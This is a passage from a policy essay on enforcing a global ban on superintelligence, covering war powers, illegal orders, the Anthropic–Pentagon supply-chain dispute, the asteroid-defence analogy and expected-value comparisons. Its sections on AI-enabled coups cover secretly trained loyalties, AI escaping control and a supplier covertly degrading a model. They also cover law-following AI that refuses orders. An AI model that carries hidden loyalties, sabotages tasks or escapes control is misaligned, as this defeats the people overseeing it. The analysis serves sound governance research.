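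Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, cautions that they will still lack the votes to overcome a Senate filibuster and will be nowhere near the number needed to override a veto. They will therefore need to attach limits on the war to legislation that Trump wants badly enough to accept both.

Funding is the obvious way for Congress to restrain a president's use of force. Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to stop a war over a president's objection, but either chamber can refuse a request for new funds by a simple majority. In June 1973 President Nixon vetoed a spending bill that would have cut off the bombing of Cambodia. Congress persisted, and because the government needed money, Nixon accepted a cut-off date of 15 August. The bombing stopped that day. This kind of pressure takes months,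 so it works much better against a long war like the one with Iran than against a raid that ends within hours. The new majorities will also run the committees, which can demand documents and question officials under oath.

### Soldiers and their lawyers

American soldiers must obey lawful orders and refuse plainly unlawful ones. Isacson and Walsh cite a military legal handbook that tells soldiers who doubt an order to ask for clarification first. If a reasonable person would still recognise the act as wrong, the soldier has a duty to disobey. The threshold is high because an army could hardly function if every soldier acted on their own legal theories.

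The Pentagon's law of war manual gives firing on shipwrecked people as an example of a clearly illegal order. On 2 September 2025, after reportedly consulting his command's top military lawyer, the commander ordered a second strike, on the first boat's two survivors, and his forces obeyed. The White House said the purpose was to make sure the boat was destroyed. If the duty to refuse illegal orders did not prevent this strike, it is unlikely to prevent an attack whose legality depends on secret intelligence about what a building contains.

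The Office of Legal Counsel signed its secret opinion on the boat strikes three days later. An executive order from February 2025 had made the president's and attorney general's views of the law binding on everyone in the executive branch, so military lawyers must, at least formally, accept the opinion when they advise commanders. An officer who refuses to take part has to maintain that the Justice Department is wrong, probably without having read its reasoning, and may face a court martial. Those who obey have a good defence if a later government prosecutes, because criminal intent would be hard to prove when the department had said the strikes were legal. The opinion reportedly includes a long section on such defences.

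Paul Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official, argues that the opinion protects officers less than it appears to. If it relies on false claims, prosecutors could charge officers who knew or should have known that the claims were false. That might worry a general, but a drone pilot seldom knows enough to be at risk.

The administration also changed who gave the legal advice. Hegseth dismissed senior military lawyers in February 2025, saying he did not want them to be "roadblocks" to a president's orders. When the CIA's lawyers resisted having the agency strike traffickers, Stephen Miller took the plan to the Pentagon. The top lawyer at Southern Command also objected, but more senior officials overruled him.

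Admiral Alvin Holsey, who led the command and had reportedly urged caution, announced in October that he would retire about two years early. In November the chief lawyer to the Joint Chiefs advised that an officer given an illegal order should ask to retire instead of resigning in protest. That advice has the benefit of keeping the armed forces out of politics, but it also means that people with doubts leave quietly, and the force is left with those who have none. Some junior officers asked for written approval before taking part in strikes, but Isacson and Walsh describe objections and departures rather than crews refusing to fire.

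Soldiers' refusal to obey has worked better against coups. In August 1991 the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempt to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Those soldiers could see the crowd and knew whose building it was. A crew ordered to bomb one data centre rather than another has no similar way to tell that its government has diverted the mission. Publishing the legal opinion would help a little, because officers and their lawyers could compare an order with the reasons for it.

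### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Armed forces increasingly depend on software that they cannot write themselves. Anthropic's model Claude was one of the few leading AI models available for classified work when American forces captured Maduro. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* quotes a report by the news site Semafor that officials monitoring the operation had Claude on their screens through software from the data company Palantir. An Anthropic official later discussed the raid with a Palantir executive, who inferred that Anthropic disapproved and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied that it had objected. Claude's contribution to the raid is not public and may have been minor.

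Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out two uses, the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person involved. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use". On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Hegseth also said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The same day, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified systems. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* puts the value of the threatened Pentagon contract at up to $200 million.

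Part of the government's case is that voters elect a president and a Congress to decide how the country fights, and nobody elected Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Stratechery quotes Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, who asks what "autonomous" and "defensive" would mean in practice, for example if a carrier group sat off a hostile coast. Someone has to answer such questions during an operation, and it should not be the supplier. The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it failed at a task the military relied on. Stratechery argues that if AI becomes as powerful as Amodei predicts, no government will tolerate a private company controlling it independently.

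Anthropic replied that current AI is too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law has not kept up with AI. The government can already buy Americans' location and browsing records without a warrant, and AI could assemble these into a picture of anyone's life. The company said its two exceptions had not, to its knowledge, held up military use of its models. The Pentagon soon bought from another supplier.

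The democratic argument is strong against letting a chief executive choose which wars to fight, but weaker against a company that states its terms before signing and lets the customer walk away. "Any lawful use" also sounds more restrictive than it is, because the government's own lawyers decide what is lawful and can keep their reasoning secret, as they did with the boat strikes.

The courts have split because the government used two different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation made under one of them. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her finding that officials wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising them. She pointed out that Hegseth had proposed forcing the company to supply its technology only days before he declared the company a danger.

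On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear more of them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version once it was in use. The judges still thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. The dissenting judge wrote that openly enforcing restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's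 *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Under the ruling, the Pentagon can still remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the rest of the government is not barred from buying it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018.

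Even a complete victory for Anthropic would do little to prevent diversion. Neither of its exceptions covers capturing a foreign president, blockading tankers or bombing a data centre, as long as people choose the targets. A supplier could write stricter terms, but it would face the same difficulty as the European allies. Its refusal would matter only if the military could not quickly replace it, and then one firm would have a veto over national defence, which would make the government's complaint much more convincing. The punishment of Anthropic may also discourage other firms from trying to set limits. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself makes this argument.

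### When machines replace the people who might refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove one of the oldest protections against tyranny. Anyone seizing a country has needed soldiers to fight and officials to run the state, and could be stopped if enough of them refused. Once AI systems can do those jobs, a leader no longer needs human cooperation to do them. The leader might order AI systems built to be loyal to one person, or somebody might secretly train a loyalty into them. A small group might also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan better than everyone else.

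The argument applies less strongly to diversion, because most of the armed forces would be following orders as usual, whereas a coup has to overcome resistance from much of the state. Replacing people with AI would remove only the few who object, and the boat strikes show that a government can already get around them. Losing witnesses might matter more. The public learned about the second strike of 2 September because the Washington Post reported it in November. If software had chosen the target, fired the missile and filed the report, far fewer people would have been able to tell anyone.

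But people can also build AI systems to refuse. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, warns against "AI henchmen", agents that will break any law for whoever controls them. It proposes that in high-stakes settings such as government, AI agents should obey their users only within the law, and refuse orders that would violate core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Older proposals involved translating a few rules into code, but the paper points out that current models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts, so they could follow a much wider range of laws. Threats of a court martial or a lost pension would not deter such a system, so it might refuse more reliably than a frightened officer.

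The difficulty is deciding whose reading of the law the system would follow. If it followed the executive's, it would accept the secret opinion and sink the boats. The administration would surely want this, since it already requires its human employees to accept the attorney general's view of the law. If the system followed its maker's reading, the government could treat that as a private company writing restrictions on national defence into its product, and the September ruling suggests that the government could blacklist the company for doing so.

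Following the courts would be better. The system could try to predict what an independent judge would decide, and refuse if the judge would clearly find the action illegal. That would probably have protected the two men on the wreckage. It would help much less with whether a president may start a war, because judges have mostly declined to rule on that. For disputed cases, designers could make the system wait for approval from a named judge or a few legislators, like a chip that stops without a signature, though this would cause some delay.

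An AI system that followed only American law might still have helped with the raid on Caracas, since government lawyers have an arguable case that the president could order it. The draft superintelligence treaty could address this by requiring members to write its purpose clause into their own laws. A system built to obey those laws would have grounds to refuse a strike meant for conquest. But it would have only the information about the target that its commanders gave it, and a government that was lying to its allies about a data centre could give the system false information too.

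## Whether the force adds more risk than it removes

None of the limits on an enforcement force is reliable, so anyone deciding whether to build one has to compare the catastrophe it might prevent with the harm it might do if diverted. Two astronomers made this comparison in 1994 for a system to protect the Earth from asteroids and concluded that nobody should build it yet.

### The asteroid argument

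Since 1967 people have proposed using nuclear explosions to push an approaching asteroid off course. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, gave these rough figures for the danger from natural impacts:

| Average interval | Size of object | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | A few tens of metres | As much energy as the largest nuclear weapon ever exploded |
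| 10,000 years | 200 metres | Possibly a change in global climate |
| 500,000 years | About 1.5 kilometres | Collapse of agriculture, with perhaps 1.5 billion deaths |
| 1,000,000 years | 2.5 kilometres | Tens of times the energy of the world's nuclear arsenal |

A global catastrophe every 500,000 years means a chance of about 1 in 5,000 in any century. The death toll averages 3,000 a year, compared with about 3 million a year from smoking at the time.

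Equipment that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push a harmless one towards it. Sagan and Ostro thought this would be harder, but not ten or a hundred times harder. They gave the example of 1991 OA, an asteroid that explosions totalling about 60 megatons could steer into the Earth in 2070. Of the hundred or so large asteroids then known to cross the Earth's orbit, only about one a century would pass close enough to use. But astronomers wanted to find nearly all of the estimated 2,000 so they could warn of natural impacts, and an attacker with the full list might need only a few years to pick one and redirect it. A chip registry carries a similar risk, because it is also a list of targets.

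Sagan and Ostro worried less about ordinary wars than about leaders who don't mind dying and so might not fear retaliation. They cited Hitler, who in 1945 ordered the destruction of what Germans would need to survive. They also thought an attacker might hide the explosions from other countries by setting them off behind the asteroid, 300 million kilometres away. They considered it wildly unrealistic to give the technology only to the United Nations, or to spread it among many countries so that each could check the others.

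Even a perfect defence could remove only the natural risk of a catastrophic impact, which is 1 in 5,000 per century. If the equipment created a greater chance of an equally bad deliberate impact, the world would be safer without it. Sagan and Ostro could not estimate the probability of misuse, but thought it was probably much higher than that of a natural catastrophe.

Sagan and Ostro therefore wanted to build telescopes first. A survey costing $300 million could find more than 95% of the large asteroids in 30 years, and would probably give decades of warning, enough time to build a defence. The exception was long-period comets, which come from the outer solar system and might arrive with a few months' warning. Comets make up as much as a quarter of the serious danger, but Sagan and Ostro thought a defence against the long-period ones was unaffordable and would bring even worse risks.

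### Why asteroids make poor weapons

The charity adviser Founders Pledge thinks Sagan and Ostro exaggerated the danger. Its paper *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues that hitting Earth with an asteroid takes much better tracking and steering than deflecting one, because Earth is a small target in space and a defender can send the asteroid anywhere else. If an attacker did aim an asteroid at Earth, another country could push it off course again, which would be easier than aiming it.

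An asteroid would also be a bad weapon for nearly any military purpose. It would kill the attacker's friends and ruin land worth capturing, everybody could see it coming, and it could be used only once. At best, it would arrive months after the decision to use it, according to a RAND study cited by Founders Pledge, so the war might be over before it hit.

This is a weak answer to someone worried about a leader like Hitler. Founders Pledge concedes that armed forces sometimes build weapons of doubtful use, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons, and that groups such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo have come close to wanting everyone dead. A better answer is that anyone able to redirect an asteroid could make simpler weapons of mass destruction for much less money. A cult that wants to kill billions would do better with an engineered disease. Founders Pledge still expects the risk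 to grow if people settle other planets, because a colony on Mars could bombard the Earth without harming itself.

Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin, in *Enabling planetary defense* (2026), agree that practical constraints have mostly discredited the fear that someone would aim an asteroid at Earth. But they think the equipment has other military uses. A spacecraft built to ram an asteroid looks a lot like an anti-satellite weapon, and a laser that can burn an asteroid's surface can also damage satellites. Governments are far more likely to want these uses than to want to end the world, so Sagan and Ostro may have correctly feared diversion but expected the wrong kind.

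Even a force used only to prevent catastrophe could hurt people who had been safe. In December 2024 astronomers found an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that at first seemed to have a 1.3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, possibly in India. Kendal and colleagues note that a deflection that fell short could move an impact from one country to another, and that nobody had clear authority to decide whether to take that risk. Later observations ruled out the impact.

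### What carries over to AI

Most of the reasons not to worry about the misuse of asteroid defences don't apply to a force that enforces rules on AI. A missile needs no more accuracy to hit a ministry than to hit a data centre, so a force equipped for its permitted job is also equipped for the forbidden one. Missiles, hackers and naval blockades are also good weapons, because governments can use them quickly, repeatedly and against a chosen target, without destroying everything they might want to capture.

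The point about easier weapons partly applies here. The United States can bomb a ministry without an AI treaty, just as a cult can kill people without an asteroid. But a government that wanted to turn off another country's computers would have no easy substitute for a switch built into the chips.

The danger from AI may also be much greater than the danger from asteroids. Many experts give a 10% chance of human extinction from AI, which is 500 times the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact in a century, and extinction would be worse than such an impact. If those experts are roughly right, an AI enforcement force could bring far more risk of diversion than an asteroid defence and still be worth having.

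The advice to wait is harder to apply to AI because it depended on decades of warning, and Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will develop dangerous abilities. They want limits in place before anyone trains such a system, because afterwards inspectors would have to control everyone who ran it as well as everyone who trained new ones. But Sagan and Ostro's separation of telescopes from bombs is still useful, since governments could start counting chips years before they agreed on whether to strike anybody.

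### The comparison in numbers

A force is worth having if

fall in the probability of catastrophe × loss if it happens > added expected harm from diversion

If we count only lives, in a world of 8 billion people, a force that cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. If its possible diversion also adds one percentage point to the risk of a war that kills 2 billion people, 20 million more people die on average, and the force is still well worth having. But if the force cuts extinction risk by only a tenth of a point, it saves 8 million lives while the added risk of war still kills 20 million, so the world is better off without it.

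| Fall in extinction risk | Expected lives saved | Rise in risk of the war | Expected lives lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 80 million | 1 point | 20 million | +60 million |
| 0.25 points | 20 million | 1 point | 20 million | 0 |
| 0.1 points | 8 million | 1 point | 20 million | −12 million |
| 0.1 points | 8 million | 0.1 points | 2 million | +6 million |

Small wars barely change the result. A hundred wars that each killed 10,000 people would kill a million people in total, which is equivalent to an eightieth of a percentage point of extinction risk.

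Damage to the ban can matter much more. Suppose the force cuts extinction risk by one percentage point if nobody diverts it. If somebody does, the other members leave and hide their chips, and the risk ends up one point higher than with no force. With a 30% chance of diversion, the average cut is 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4 points, which saves 32 million lives. That still exceeds the 20 million from the war. With a 40% chance, the average cut is 0.2 points, which saves 16 million, so the force is no longer worth having.

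Supporters also have to separate the force's effect from the ban's. Suppose the risk is 10% with no ban, 4% with a ban that relies on persuasion, inspections and sanctions, and 3% with a ban that members also enforce with missiles. The missiles then account for only one percentage point of the seven-point reduction, and the rest of the ban accounts for the other six.

The same reasoning applies to the size of the force. If a few missiles would cut the risk by 0.9 percentage points but cause 5 million expected deaths, and a large fleet would cut it by a full point but cause 20 million, either would be better than no force. But the fleet's extra tenth of a point would prevent 8 million expected deaths and cause another 15 million, so governments should choose the missiles.

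Estimates of the risk of extinction rest on expert opinion and differ enormously, and nobody has a good estimate of how much a threat of air strikes would lower that risk. There is more evidence about diversion, but it comes from a handful of cases. The arithmetic is therefore mainly useful for finding which disagreements matter. Whether the United States would invade another Venezuela, for example, may hardly affect the answer.

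### An argument that permits almost anything

When everyone could die, a very small reduction in risk can justify very large harms. An attack that kills 100,000 people can be expected to save more lives than it takes if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 80,000. No intelligence agency can measure a probability that finely, so no outsider could show that a government had got it wrong. Counting the people who would otherwise be born in future centuries makes the loss larger and the attack easier to defend.

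This makes superintelligence the best pretext available. A government that wants its neighbour's oil only has to claim that there is a tiny chance of a forbidden cluster somewhere in that country. Even if we assumed that 99 out of every 100 such claims were lies, an attack would still pass the test if it would cut the risk by more than 1 in 800 when the claim was true.

Good reasons to worry about AI in general don't settle whether to believe a particular claim. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that people should take experts' warnings of extinction seriously, partly because many of the experts are independent of the industry. That is sensible, but their warnings give no information about what is inside a particular building.

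One reply is that a government that counts small chances of benefit must also count small chances of harm. If a 1-in-80,000 chance of preventing extinction matters, so does a 1-in-80,000 chance that the attack starts a nuclear war killing 2 billion people, which amounts to 25,000 expected deaths. But this rule protects countries with powerful allies more than isolated ones, because an attack on an isolated country is less likely to spread.

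Governments would probably do better to compare the risks only once, when they decide what sort of force to have and what rules it should follow. They would then judge each attack by narrower questions, such as whether the building holds a forbidden cluster and whether cutting its power would be enough. Rules like these would occasionally forbid an attack that was expected to reduce the overall risk. But if a government could set the rules aside whenever it thought the stakes were high enough, they would not constrain it in the situation they were written for.

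### Building the force before the danger is clear

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best case that waiting may be unsafe, contrary to Sagan and Ostro's view. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he imagines that nuclear bombs had turned out to be easy to make from glass, metal and a battery. Banning them would hardly help, because a few people in every million might want to destroy a city whatever the penalty. He hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually make something this bad possible, and will then almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a halving of economic output for more than a decade.

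Nick Bostrom argues in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" that the world is vulnerable because governments cannot reliably stop every dangerous person or solve global problems that affect their own security, and because many people act selfishly and a few would destroy everything. He thinks stopping dangerous people calls for much stronger preventive policing. In the extreme version, everybody would wear a camera and microphone around their neck, and software would monitor the recordings. This would cost $140 a person each year, less than 1% of the world's income. He thinks solving the global problems calls for global governance strong enough to stop a state from using or building dangerous technology.

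Superintelligence mostly falls into the second gap for now, because training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive chips, which are hard to hide. But Scher and colleagues warn that if algorithms keep improving, home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor all of them. A force that had to watch every home would be much more harmful in the wrong hands than one that watched data centres, so delay may increase the risk the force adds relative to the risk it removes, even if the danger from AI stays the same.

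Bostrom doubts that governments would act in time even after a danger became obvious. In the Cold War the nuclear powers accepted that they might destroy one another, and after decades of negotiation they still had thousands of warheads. Some inventions might give only hours or days of warning, which is too little time to build anything. He suggests that governments could build a surveillance system in advance and leave most of it unused, but he recognises that even an idle system makes oppression more likely. Sagan and Ostro describe the same dilemma but estimate the warning time differently.

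He also warns that better surveillance could protect dictators from rebellion and let an intolerant majority punish anyone who was different. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow people to try anything else. If that lasted for centuries, it could be almost as bad as extinction, so the force may add a risk of very large loss as well as remove one.

Bostrom does not conclude that the world should build such a system. He leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. He also says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough for one dominant superpower to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency, even by means that were not fully legitimate. He says this would prevent the devastation but does not recommend it.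 An ambitious superpower could easily use the argument to justify coercing other states, and in that world none of them would be strong enough to object.

### Tyranny with and without a ban

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute admits that its draft treaty could help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues say that governments could misuse the measures to concentrate chips in fewer places, monitor training runs and track researchers. But they think the present path is much worse, because if somebody builds and controls a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people could end up with more power than any government has ever had. A ban would give everyone else time to set up institutions that could restrain such people.

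That is a strong argument for people who expect companies to be able to control a superintelligence. It is weaker coming from Scher and colleagues, who do not think companies are on track to do so. If they are right, most attempts to take power with a superintelligence would kill the would-be dictators along with everyone else, and permanent tyranny would be a fairly small part of the danger. Their case for the ban would then rest on the risk of extinction, as it mostly does already. Readers can still support the ban whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about control, though for different reasons.

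The total risk of diversion also grows with the length of the ban, which Scher and colleagues think may have to last for decades. If the chance of a serious diversion were 1% a year, the chance of at least one over 30 years would be 26%. Superintelligence could be a danger for just as long, so the two risks should be compared over the same period.

To reduce the danger of misuse, they suggest sharing powers among several countries, keeping legal authority narrow and being open. Their draft falls short on sharing powers, because it lets the United States and China judge themselves. They also discuss authoritarianism mainly as something that governments do to their own people. Comparing the ban with a race to superintelligence does not settle whether the ban should include a promise not to punish air strikes.

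### How often states would need force

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that governments that understood the danger would seldom have to be stopped by force. It begins with two assumptions made by people who want the United States to win a race to superintelligence: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well-informed and put survival first. If both are true, the paper argues, racing is foolish. A rival that saw the United States about to gain such an advantage might attack first. The system might escape control. If it stayed under control, the few people who ran it would have the same advantage over the rest of their country.

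They model the choice with payoffs like these. If both states hold back, each gets 10. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. Each state does better to hold back if the other does too. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, it expects 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so it should hold back whenever q is more than 1 in 9. Inspections would not have to be very good to provide that much confidence.

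The result depends heavily on what a state expects to gain by racing alone. If that is worth 9 instead of 2, holding back is rational only if there is at least an even chance that its rival will too. If it is worth more than 10, no amount of trust makes holding back rational. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad. A rational United States would then build one, even though the project might kill everybody.

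They think that once leaders understand the danger, the prospect of war may be enough enforcement, without an agreed plan for air strikes. Relying on that prospect would avoid most of the new risk from diversion, because governments would not have to promise in advance to tolerate one another's attacks. It would still depend on force, however, since the prospect of war deters a state only if somebody might actually attack it.

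A force can be worth having even if nobody expects to use it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that some government or private group would otherwise build a superintelligence despite the ban, that a ready force would prevent half of these attempts, and that 40% of the successful ones would kill everyone. The force then cuts extinction risk by one percentage point, saving 80 million lives in expectation, as in the first example. Katzke and Futerman's argument is convincing about the United States and China if their leaders come to believe in the danger. It is much less convincing about a leader who is reckless or has decided that the experts are wrong.

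### Thierer's case against global control

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, thinks trying to control AI worldwide would be hopeless and dangerous. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023), he asks whether trying to remove one existential risk could create a bigger one. Bans could make governments more hostile to one another, and a system for watching researchers could become a means of controlling everybody. He quotes the writer Maxwell Tabarrok, who calls global totalitarianism an existential risk in itself. Thierer also expects monitoring to discourage useful research, including work on technologies that would reduce other dangers.

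He has good historical reasons to doubt that states would comply. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly built them on a huge scale. He admits that the worst fears about nuclear weapons have not come true, but points out that bombs are very expensive to make, which may explain this as much as the treaties do. Code is easier to copy and hide than uranium, though this is less of a problem for a ban on the largest AI projects as long as they need buildings full of costly chips.

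Thierer writes that Bostrom considers mass surveillance worth the sacrifice. Bostrom does not say this in his paper, but Thierer's main point does not depend on Bostrom's view.

His complaints that the system would be totalitarian and that it would be too weak to catch a rogue state can both be true. A government can search ordinary people's homes for drugs and still fail to stop the cartels. An AI ban could burden thousands of honest researchers while a determined state hid its chips in a mountain. The world would then suffer most of the harm from diversion and gain very little safety. This is the case in which the force cuts extinction risk by only a tenth of a point.

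Thierer would rely on constant communication between countries, informal standards and professional ethics. He also wants the United States to match its adversaries' AI capabilities. If a large part of the danger comes from the race itself, that policy could kill far more people than a diverted force would. The policy would not prevent diversion either, because the United States would still have its bombers, with better AI to guide them, and no agreement about which data centres it may bomb. But no one would control a global registry or off-switch, so countries such as Brazil and Japan would have less to fear.
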